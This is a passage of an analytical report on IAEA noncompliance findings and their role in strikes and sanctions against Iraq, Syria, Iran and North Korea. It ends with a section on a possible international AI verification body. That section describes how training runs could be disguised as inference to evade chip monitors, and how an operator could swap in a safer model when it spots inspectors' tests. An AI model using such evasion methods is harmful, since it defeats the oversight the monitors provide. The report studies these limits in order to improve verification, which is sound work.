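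Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, was among those who thought the attacks could be lawful. He asks whether the enemy intends to attack and is capable of it, and whether this is the last opportunity to stop it. Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, concluded that the attacks were illegal. Kevin Jon Heller argues that the "last opportunity" test is not yet law, because only the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia and Israel accept it.

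Under Schmitt's test, a noncompliance finding could count as evidence of capability, or perhaps of intent. Masumy and Malakouti reject its use as evidence of capability, because neither noncompliance nor the IAEA's inability to verify a programme proves that a state has a weapon or is about to get one. They are right, given what the Board found. There was also substantial evidence that Iran was not about to get a weapon. American intelligence reports from early 2025, which Galbraith summarises, estimated that Iran could make weapon-usable uranium within days but was at least a year from a missile warhead and had not decided to build one.

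The other defence does not depend on imminence. On this view, Israel and Iran were already at war after their exchanges of fire in 2024, so Israel did not need a new Iranian armed attack to justify further force, and an IAEA noncompliance finding would be irrelevant to whether its strikes were lawful. Galbraith objects that months had passed since Iran's last direct attack, and that the scale of Israel's campaign raises doubts about whether it was necessary and proportionate.

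The United States relied on the same theory in 2026, when the theory was weaker. The critic in Just Security points out that the American government had announced a ceasefire in June 2025, so the attack of 28 February was a new use of force. He argues that the letter confuses the law on how to fight a war with the law on when a state may start one. He also cites the resignation letter of the government's counterterrorism chief, who wrote that Iran posed no imminent threat. Omani mediators expected technical talks to continue the following week, which undermines the claim that peaceful means had run out. Kirkpatrick had faulted Israel in 1981 for failing to exhaust such means. Israel's delegate maintained that the 2026 operation was fully in line with the Charter.

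### The four attacks against the four tests

| Attack | Target's standing with the Board | Did the attacker cite a finding? | First response in the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, June 1981 | Clean record | None existed | Unanimous condemnation |
| Syria, September 2007 | No finding until 2011 | None existed | None |
| Iran, June 2025 | In noncompliance since the day before | Israel did, in one sentence of its letter; the United States did not in its letter | Divided debate |
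| Iran, from February 2026 | Same finding, not remedied | The United States did not in its letter; Israel mentioned blocked inspections in a speech | Divided debate |

Israel cited the IAEA's noncompliance finding in June 2025, but only after the attack had begun. It described the finding accurately but presented it alongside other statements in a misleading way. The American government left the finding out of both letters. Nothing suggests that either government used it to ask for support before the attack, and they had little time to do so in the few hours between the vote and the first bombs.

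Western governments criticised Israel much less in 2025 than in 1981, which is the best evidence that the IAEA's noncompliance finding against Iran made the strikes more acceptable. Because of the finding, Iran lacked the clean record that had strengthened Iraq's case. But other things had changed too. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel the year before and was arming groups that fought it. Iran was also supplying Russia with drones for the war in Ukraine, which the French ambassador raised in the same speech as the finding. And many people had decided that Israel was right to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after inspectors discovered in 1991 how far Iraq's secret nuclear programme had gone.

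The American position had changed most. In 1981 the United States voted for resolution 487, which condemned Israel. In June 2025 it knew of the attack in advance and then took part, and it could have vetoed any resolution against either country. The lack of a similar resolution in 2025 is therefore not evidence of how many governments accepted the attack. The states that softened their language cited fear of an Iranian bomb and support for Israel's security. No government is known to have dropped an objection because of the Board's vote.

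The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 would almost certainly have happened even without the IAEA Board's June 2025 noncompliance finding. Israel's preparations predated the Board's vote. Just Security reports that the attackers chose when to strike in 2026 because they had a chance to kill Iran's supreme leader.

Osirak and Dair Alzour are clear examples of similar force used without a Board finding of noncompliance. Another is Iraq's repeated bombing of Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor during the Iran–Iraq war, when the Board had not yet made a finding against any state. In April 1985 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to Blix that the IAEA was either "totally impotent" or strongly biased. Blix replied that he saw insufficient grounds for calling a special meeting of the Board, since the plant was incomplete and contained no nuclear material. Castelli shows that neither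 the UN nor the IAEA ever directly condemned the raids. Iran had few supporters in that war and, despite its clean safeguards record, received less sympathy than Iraq had in 1981.

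## Findings that did not lead to force: North Korea, Libya and Romania

Governments have attacked nuclear sites both with and without a noncompliance finding. No government responded with force to the Board's findings against Romania, North Korea and Libya. Romania and Libya had admitted their violations. North Korea, however, shut inspectors out, left the NPT and tested six nuclear weapons between 2006 and 2017. If findings were a major cause of attacks, North Korea should have been an early target.

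### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and had eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but took more than six years. When inspectors arrived in May 1992, officials told them that North Korea had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, in a single run in 1990. Laboratory tests of samples instead pointed to several runs on different dates. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate, and chemical separation removes the americium that has built up, so the americium in a sample shows roughly how long ago the separation took place. The additional runs meant that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it declared, but nobody outside the country could tell how much.

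Waste from the undeclared runs would have helped to settle the question. *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay 2015) recounts that Blix first requested "visits" to two suspected waste sites, because "special inspection", the formal term for a check beyond the routine ones, sounded like an accusation. After North Korea refused a special inspection as well, the Board saw American satellite pictures of a trench running from the reprocessing plant to an underground tank. No government had shared intelligence with the Board before. North Korea's ambassador called the pictures fakes, and on 12 March 1993 his government announced it was leaving the NPT.

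On 1 April the Board found North Korea in noncompliance by 28 votes to 2 and referred it to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against, and Syria was among the four that abstained.

The Council responded on 11 May by adopting resolution 825, with China abstaining. China had opposed anything stronger, so the resolution only "called upon" North Korea to comply, without a deadline or a threat of sanctions. More Board members had voted for this finding than for either of the later ones against Iran, but the vote did not persuade China, whose cooperation mattered most.

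### Why the United States dropped its plan to strike in 1994

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. The following spring its engineers began unloading fuel from the Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. The spent fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs. Blix reported that North Korea was "continuing to widen its non-compliance", and on 10 June 1994 the Board adopted his words and suspended non-medical assistance to the country, a penalty allowed by Article XII.C. North Korea left the IAEA three days later.

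William Perry, the American defence secretary, had ordered a plan to destroy Yongbyon from the air. His planners were confident they could wreck the site without spreading radioactivity, but they could not protect Seoul, which lies about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. American commanders expected a war to cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first ninety days.

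Perry set the strike aside and recommended sanctions. North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, so he also recommended sending more troops to South Korea. On 16 June President Bill Clinton was discussing the reinforcements with his advisers when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, had told Carter that he would freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay.

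A noncompliance finding was in force, the evidence was good and the target was a handful of buildings, but the United States did not attack because North Korea could retaliate against Seoul. This is an exception to Fuhrmann and Kreps's result that the danger of retaliation does not deter attacks on nuclear programmes. The finding gave Washington an argument for sanctions, but China was reluctant to support them, and Carter's trip ended the effort before the Security Council voted.

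Resolving the finding then became a condition of a deal between North Korea and the United States. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze five nuclear facilities in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and the promise of normal relations. It would receive key parts for the reactors only after the IAEA confirmed that it was fully complying with safeguards. ElBaradei disliked the arrangement because it postponed the inspections that could have settled the plutonium question, and so left North Korea in what he called "an automatic state of noncompliance".

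The framework collapsed in late 2002, after American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme. North Korea sent the inspectors home in December and declared its withdrawal from the NPT complete on 11 January 2003. On 12 February the Board found it in "further non-compliance" and referred it to the Council again. No Board member voted against, and this time China voted in favour. The Council, however, could not agree on any action.

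In spring 2003 American forces invaded Iraq, where IAEA inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. That August American diplomats began talks with North Korea, which had expelled IAEA inspectors the previous December.

### Sanctions for testing, not for noncompliance

The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea exploded a bomb on 9 October 2006. Resolution 1718 followed five days later. The Board did not discuss the test until November, and its inspectors had played no part in detecting it, which is the job of a separate organisation in Vienna. In the preamble to resolution 1718 the Council recalled resolution 825, but it acted because of the test. These are the main sanctions resolutions, all of which the Council adopted unanimously:

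| Resolution | What prompted it | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1718, October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans trade in heavy weapons and the sale of luxury goods; freezes assets |
| 1874, June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Bans nearly all arms exports; sets up a panel of experts |
| 2094, March 2013 | Third nuclear test | Restricts banking and transfers of cash |
| 2270, March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test and a satellite launch | Requires states to inspect all cargo to and from North Korea |
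| 2321, November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Caps coal exports |
| 2371, August 2017 | Long-range missile tests | Bans exports of coal, iron and seafood |
| 2375, September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Bans textile exports; limits oil imports; bars most new work permits for North Koreans abroad |
| 2397, December 2017 | Long-range missile test | Cuts the limit on refined oil; orders North Korean workers home within two years |

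The UN sanctions on North Korea go much further than those on Iran, which never restricted Iran's oil sales. The IAEA findings of 1993 and 2003 contributed little to the North Korean sanctions. They gave the Council a benchmark for its demand that North Korea return to the NPT and to safeguards, but by themselves they produced no sanctions in thirteen years.

China voted for every one of these resolutions but also limited them. It is North Korea's main trading partner, has had a defence treaty with it since 1961, and fears its collapse. In September 2017 an American draft would have let navies use force to stop listed ships. China and Russia objected, and the final text required the consent of a ship's flag state for a search on the high seas. As with Iran, the Council acted under Article 41 and authorised no force.

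By then North Korea had missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. President Trump threatened in September 2017 to "totally destroy" the country, and nine months later he met its leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore.

Governments and commentators give three reasons, of unequal weight, why nobody has attacked North Korea: its nuclear weapons, China's veto in the Security Council and the threat to Seoul. The weapons matter a great deal now, but in 1994, when the United States came closest to attacking, North Korea had at most enough plutonium for one or two. China's veto explains why the Council never authorised force, though the United States has not waited for authorisation elsewhere. Only the threat to Seoul was fully in place in 1994. The Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear activities* (2026) reports that Israel bombed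 a Syrian reactor in 2007 that North Korea had apparently built. The threat to Seoul is also consistent with the fact that nobody bombed North Korea itself.

### Enforcement without a UN panel

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had investigated sanctions violations since 2009, and the panel closed at the end of April. Russia was by then firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine, and the panel had been investigating their use. The sanctions have no expiry date, so Russia cannot end them with a veto as it did the panel's monitoring. The Council's sanctions committee still operates, and *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026) records that it amended one entry on its list on 13 November 2026.

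In October 2024, the United States and ten allies and partners set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) as a substitute for the UN panel. Its latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), covers North Koreans whom their government sends abroad to earn money, with long chapters on China and Russia. (DPRK stands for North Korea's official name.) Before publishing, the team wrote to 35 countries to let them respond. It draws on its members' own information and on open sources. The UN panel had Chinese and Russian experts, but the MSMT has no members from either country. If Thompson's theory of neutral institutions is right, the team's conclusions, however accurate, should persuade few governments that did not already agree.

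A human rights group in Seoul and a British research group reported in June 2026 that North Korea's banned coal exports had rebounded, using a shipping network that runs through China and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). In October eleven countries and the European Union reaffirmed the sanctions. North Korea's foreign ministry replied that pressure would not affect the country's position as a nuclear weapons state, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The ministry is probably right, since twenty years of sanctions have not made North Korea give up its weapons.

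### Two governments that reported themselves

In April 1992 Romania asked the IAEA to inspect one of its laboratories. Staff reorganising a research institute at Pitești had found about 100 milligrams of undeclared plutonium from 1985, when Nicolae Ceaușescu still ruled the country. This was one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity. Blix reported noncompliance on 16 June. The next day the Board's chair took note of "non-compliance by the former regime", thanked the new government and said its corrections satisfied the Board. The report to the Council was for information only.

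Romania's new rulers welcomed the inspection, and ElBaradei thought they wanted it to discredit Ceaușescu further. The noncompliance finding did them no harm, since the country had already overthrown and shot him. South Korea, by contrast, later avoided a finding over similarly small amounts of nuclear material after lobbying hard.

Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya had bought centrifuge equipment and a nuclear weapon design from the smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, it renounced its nuclear weapons programme. Libya had been trying to get sanctions lifted since the 1990s, though some American officials credited the invasion of Iraq for the decision.

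The United States and Britain had left the IAEA out of their talks with Libya. When ElBaradei heard that American and British officials were about to remove the equipment before his inspectors got to it, he told the British ambassador that he would report them to the Board for interfering with his work. In January 2004 they agreed that inspectors would measure, sample and seal everything before the United States took it away.

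In March the Board found that Libya's past failures "constituted non-compliance", commended Libya for correcting them, and reported the case to the Council for information only. Findlay writes that Libya, with Iraq in mind, had wanted reassurance that no Council member would use the referral as a basis for military action. This is better evidence for the licensing argument than anything in the American letters on Iran, because a government that stood to suffer from a finding took the danger seriously. The words "for information" could not bind the Council, but they offered some reassurance because all five permanent members also sat on the Board and had accepted them.

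A noncompliance finding can therefore record good conduct. In April 2004 the Security Council's president issued a statement welcoming Libya's steps, and some governments hoped Iran would notice the reward. But the good conduct is described in the text surrounding the finding. The Board used the same operative word, noncompliance, for Libya and Iraq, so a politician who says only that the IAEA found a state noncompliant tells listeners very little.

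### Libya in 2011

In February 2011 Gaddafi's forces began killing protesters, and the protests became a civil war. On 17 March the Council adopted resolution 1973, which authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces for seven months, and in October rebels captured and killed him.

The Security Council acted in 2011 over attacks on civilians, not over the noncompliance finding, and the IAEA Board had closed the nuclear case in 2008. The old programme probably would not have saved Gaddafi. In 2003 Libya was years from a bomb and most of its centrifuges were in crates, so he gave up the possibility of a deterrent rather than a working one. He might have finished a weapon by 2011 if he had continued, but the United States and Britain already knew about the programme and would hardly have let him proceed unhindered.

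Other governments still concluded that giving up its weapons programs had left Libya open to attack. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry called the Libyan deal a trick to disarm a country before invading it, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his equipment to the West. In 2018 John Bolton, who had negotiated with ElBaradei over Libya and was now Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for disarming North Korea, and the North Koreans took this as a threat.

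Their reading is wrong about the cause of the war, but it is right that Libya's cooperation removed one reason to attack it and did not protect it from attack for other reasons. A government that thinks its enemies have many reasons to want it gone will see little value in removing one.

### Who can close a case

No IAEA text defines a return to compliance, so this report uses a working definition: a state returns to compliance when it has corrected its breaches and inspectors can confirm that its declarations are now correct and complete. Article XII.C lets the Board penalise a state that fails to take "fully corrective action" within a reasonable time, but it does not assign anyone to judge whether the action was sufficient.

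The Statute's drafters apparently did not expect to need a procedure for certifying that a state had returned to compliance. Findlay calls the Statute "charmingly naive" for assuming that states would quickly correct their noncompliance. Inspectors are also reluctant to declare any case over, since their checks never end, even for states with perfect records. As of 2015, the Secretariat had never formally certified a return to compliance. It usually moved the state back to the ordinary category in its annual safeguards report instead.

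In 2008 the United States feared that ElBaradei might clear Iran on his own authority, so it arranged for the Board to adopt a resolution on Libya as a precedent that only the Board could clear a state. In practice the Board still relied on his conclusion that the issues were "no longer outstanding at this stage". Findlay thinks the Board and the inspectors depend on each other, because the Board cannot judge the evidence without the inspectors, and the inspectors want to know how far the Board is willing to go. Carlson, in a 2009 article that Findlay quotes, likewise rejects a rigid approach to determining compliance and wants each case judged on its facts.

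The Board seems the right body to decide whether to close a case, since it made the finding and governments cite what it says. It can also close a case by simple majority, so no single government can keep one open the way a permanent member of the Security Council could keep the export ban on Iraq in place.

Deciding how much proof is enough is harder. In Libya's case, the Secretariat called a state's account "consistent" if it matched everything the inspectors knew, and "not inconsistent" if too little evidence survived to confirm it but nothing credible contradicted it. Libya's account of how it acquired its centrifuge technology was rated only "not inconsistent", but the Board closed the case. States often could not meet a stricter standard for old events, and a state that can never clear its name has less reason to cooperate.

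A lenient standard also has drawbacks. In December 2015, as part of the nuclear deal, the Board closed its consideration of Iran's past weapons research, although inspectors had just reported that some of Iran's explanations were implausible. Within a few years, the Board was again considering part of that history because of uranium traces found at undeclared sites.

The four states whose cases have ended got there by four routes:

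| State | Finding | How the case ended | Who governed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | June 1992 | The Board's chair announced that it was satisfied, in the same statement | The government that replaced Ceaușescu |
| Iraq | July 1991 | A letter from the Director General to the Council in March 2010; no Board vote | A government formed after the invasion |
| Libya | March 2004 | A Board resolution of September 2008 supporting a return to routine inspections | Gaddafi |
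| Syria | June 2011 | A Board resolution of September 2026 stating that Syria was no longer in noncompliance | The government that replaced Assad |

The Board cleared Syria more plainly than any of the other states discussed here. In 2008 it had stopped short of stating that Libya was back in compliance. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia submitted the text on Syria, and no state objected, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. Inspectors had found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, most of it in fuel rods. The metal will stay in Syria under their supervision.

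The Board acted before it had every answer. A joint statement by the Nordic and Baltic States (2026) noted that some laboratory results were still pending, and Britain's ambassador told the Board that she still wanted to know where the material had come from (Farrey 2026, *Syria*). She also said that "we now know" Assad's government had built a reactor. The inspectors still said only that this was "very likely", as they had in 2011, although their evidence had become much stronger.

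Iran joined the consensus, but its IAEA delegation's *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026) argued that the Board had acted in 2011 on assumptions and satellite pictures, and that a senior IAEA official had just admitted that attacks on Syria had impeded inspectors' access. The second point is fair, but Assad's government also obstructed the inspectors, and the discoveries of 2026 support the Board's 2011 decision.

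In three of the four cases, the government responsible for the violations had fallen before the Board or the Director General closed the case. New rulers can give inspectors full access because any findings will embarrass only their predecessors. Gaddafi is the only leader who resolved his own government's case while in power, and the governments of North Korea and Iran, whose cases remain open, both know that he was later overthrown and killed.

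## What an international AI body could find

No international body can inspect a state's work on artificial intelligence (AI) and vote that the state has broken an agreement. Proposals for an AI counterpart to the Board's noncompliance finding come mostly from researchers.

In the latest official plan, announced on 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails": people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Only the third resembles inspection,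 and it applies to companies rather than states. The announcement mentions no inspectorate, vote or penalty. Britain also has no AI statute to offer as a model, because it wants international agreement before it legislates at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a forum for debate. The panel first met in March 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says its purpose is to give governments a shared body of evidence. Its preliminary report of 1 July assesses the technology and does not judge any state's conduct. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) relates the report's warning that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of a danger is clear. An enforcement body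 would have the same problem. Governments, companies and academics then met in Geneva for a two-day Global Dialogue, previewed in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). They have not agreed on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

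### Designs that include a finding

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The authority they proposed would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict the use of the project's models. They did not explain who would vote on a violation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the next month, but his advisory body on AI decided in 2024 not to recommend such an agency yet.

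Later versions specify what developers may not do. Most measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which cap training. The caps range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, so one proposal would forbid runs almost a thousand times smaller than another would allow. Under seven of the eight, inspectors would visit data centres. Like much of the research on verification, the paper does not address who would run the system and settle disputes.

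*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies. Each government would supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that supervision met international standards. The violation would be lax oversight, so a state could lose its certificate even if nobody there had built anything dangerous. Certified states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified states. The design does not depend on a particular voting rule, though it is partly modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering and decides by consensus. Lax oversight is comparatively easy to establish because auditors can read a country's laws and watch its regulators at work. But the scheme covers only civilian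 AI, and a certificate would reveal little about a secret military project.

The most detailed design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley, California, whose researchers think that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably wipe out humanity. (Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task.) Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. These are its main rules:

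- No state may allow a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on an existing model.
- A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
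- States must restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train.

A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections. Any party could accuse another, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer did not satisfy the accuser, the case could go to an Executive Council. The council could order a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site with 24 hours' notice and determine whether there had been a violation. At first it would have two members, the United States and China, and it would take all such decisions by consensus.

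Scher and colleagues compare the draft treaty's Executive Council to the IAEA Board, but no state has a veto on the Board. The Council is more like a UN Security Council whose only members are the United States and China, each with a veto. Either could block a finding against a friendly state, or against itself, because nothing in the text stops an accused member from voting. Either could also veto decisions of the Technical Body.

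In one respect, though, a finding under the draft would go further than the Board's. If someone develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits, Article II requires the parties to assume that the aim was superintelligence. Unlike a noncompliance finding, a finding about the size of a training run would therefore also be a finding about intent.

### What inspectors could measure

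Uranium and plutonium leave physical evidence. Inspectors can weigh the material, and particles in a dust sample can reveal work that ended years earlier, as they did in North Korea in 1992. A training run may leave no such trace on the chips. It produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and the owner can copy, move or delete that file.

Inspectors would therefore have to account for the use of chips, much as IAEA inspectors now account for nuclear material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, in which the operator declares the work its chips have done. Inspectors rerun samples of that work on secure machines to check the results, and use power meters to estimate how much computing the whole site has done. If the declared work adds up to that total, the operator had no capacity left for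 a secret run.

The weakness is the margin of error. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an error of 1 per cent would hide the work of 1,000 chips. By Scher and colleagues' figures, those chips could reach the 10<sup>24</sup> cap in twelve days. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to activities that use thousands of chips for months.

They also describe other layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three already exist, but their effectiveness is unclear. States will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until much more research is done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is more hopeful, because physical inspection can often replace technology that isn't ready. However,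 this requires the state to let inspectors in.

Research in 2026 has made progress on identifying what a chip is doing. Most proposals restrict training, which creates or changes a model, more tightly than inference, which runs a finished one, but the same chips do both. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current probe on a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the four, a detector hardened against evasion caught the training at least 99 per cent of the time, even when the disguise was new to it.

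These are good results for a laboratory, but a treaty would need better ones. A day contains 17,280 five-second intervals, so a 3 per cent error rate would mean about 500 errors per chip per day. Averaging many readings would remove most of the random errors, but not those that recur whenever the chip runs a particular program, and someone who wanted to cheat would look for such programs.

Other methods have different drawbacks. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from the chip's own software, and 59 of its 93 training workloads are disguised. It cites an earlier technique that recognised inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy but increased computing time at least twelvefold. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies the power draw of a whole data centre, using simulated rather than measured traces, and warns that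 other loads can resemble training.

Even inspectors with a perfect classifier would not know whether permitted work was dangerous. Scher and colleagues point out that checking that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing harmful work, such as research towards superintelligence. They thought this tolerable because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable of contributing much to such research. By November 2026 Burnham was warning that AI development might soon involve little or no human effort, so the permitted use of chips may itself be dangerous.

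The weights and test results would be the most direct evidence of what a model can do. States would guard the weights closely, because an inspector who copied them would leave with the whole model rather than the few particles in a dust sample. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to remove data from a training site. Test results are less sensitive but also less reliable, because a dishonest operator might recognise the inspectors' questions and answer them with a safer model. In a letter to Burnham, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nothing reliably proves they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

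### "Not able to verify"

Given these tools, an AI body would more often report that it could not verify a state's compliance than that it had proved a serious violation. It could give a clean report only if it knew that it had found every important cluster of chips and understood what each was doing. Proving a violation would usually require an informer, an intelligence success or carelessness by the violating state.

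Paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model agreement lets the Board act on the same kind of uncertainty, and the draft AI treaty makes action a duty. Under Article VII, if the Technical Body judges that its methods cannot give enough assurance about a set of chips, the owner must switch them off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. A state could therefore lose the use of a data centre because the inspectors' instruments were not good enough, even if it had given them everything they asked for. This is cautious, and might be fair if it applied to everyone, but only the United States and China could veto such an order.

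The same difficulty arises when experts judge the models themselves. When the UN's scientific panel published its preliminary report, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua. Suppose a company claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. An outside evaluator who reviews the evidence might think the claim is probably right, because the models cannot yet do much harm, but still find the evidence too weak to rule out the danger.

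That could happen even if the company cooperated fully, and a government with something to hide would show inspectors less. Inspectors under the draft treaty would have an easier task, because they would assess quantities of chips and computing rather than how a model might behave. But an expert checking whether developers manage their risks, as the Manchester Compact envisages, would have to judge the model's possible behavior. If the expert concluded that the risk is probably low but that nobody can confidently rule it out, a politician could quote either half of that conclusion.

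Some violations would be easy to prove because an inspector can count chips. A cluster of 17 H100s in an undeclared room breaks the draft treaty whatever it is computing. Many such cases would involve a university or small company that had not filed a declaration. The AI body would then have to decide which cases mattered, as the IAEA Board did with South Korea's 200 milligrams of uranium, and would face the same charge of favouritism.

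### Are data centres easier to see than uranium?

For the largest sites, an AI body would have an easier job than the IAEA, because a large data centre is a huge building with its own power lines and cooling plant, while a bomb's worth of plutonium would fit in a suitcase. The table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of training time, which assume chips run at half their peak speed, with the signs of a data centre that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

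| Size (equivalent in H100s) | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | A conspicuous building and power supply |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Large cooling plant on an oddly small building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 117 days | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-metre container |
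| 16 | 2 years | Nothing distinctive |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, the power needed for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four below that level. They think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected if its owner actively hides it. Their estimate relies on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

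Chip records would help an international AI body find many frontier AI chips, but not all of them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a determined effort. An AI body would therefore start out unable to confirm that anyone's declaration was complete. Confirming completeness is also the hardest part of the IAEA's job.

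Finding a data centre also proves less than finding a secret enrichment plant, which is suspicious in itself. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, nearly all of them with ordinary customers. Most of the difficulty is in establishing what the chips are doing, not where they are.

The supply of new chips is a better reason for optimism. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced chips used for AI. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, any hidden stock would become outdated within a few years, while plutonium stays usable for thousands of years.

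Better algorithms make training harder to detect because they reduce the computing it needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, which 16 H100s could do in a month without breaking the rule on declared clusters. The amount of plutonium that counts as a significant quantity does not fall in this way. The draft treaty restricts research to slow the decline in computing needs, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce the restriction. Its drafters expect these to catch a large project, but concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new method unnoticed.

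## Whether an AI finding would license coercion

An AI body would have weaker evidence than the IAEA, yet proposals for enforcing an AI agreement go much further than the IAEA Statute, which gives the Board no power to authorise force. Under several of the AI proposals, states would sabotage or bomb data centres, in some cases before any international body has ruled on the facts.

### Who decides that there is a violation

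The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has two routes to coercion. One is Article XI, under which the Executive Council can respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, making the state give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending "Protective Actions". These actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. This route requires an international finding, so both the United States and China must consent.

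Article XII lets any party take Protective Actions on its own, without a finding, if there is "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The target can be a state that never joined. Force is a last resort, to be used after gentler steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but a party may skip those steps in an emergency. The party must publish a statement that explains the action's purpose, names the assets it is targeting and sets conditions for stopping. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council then reviews the action, but the United States or China could block a ruling against itself.

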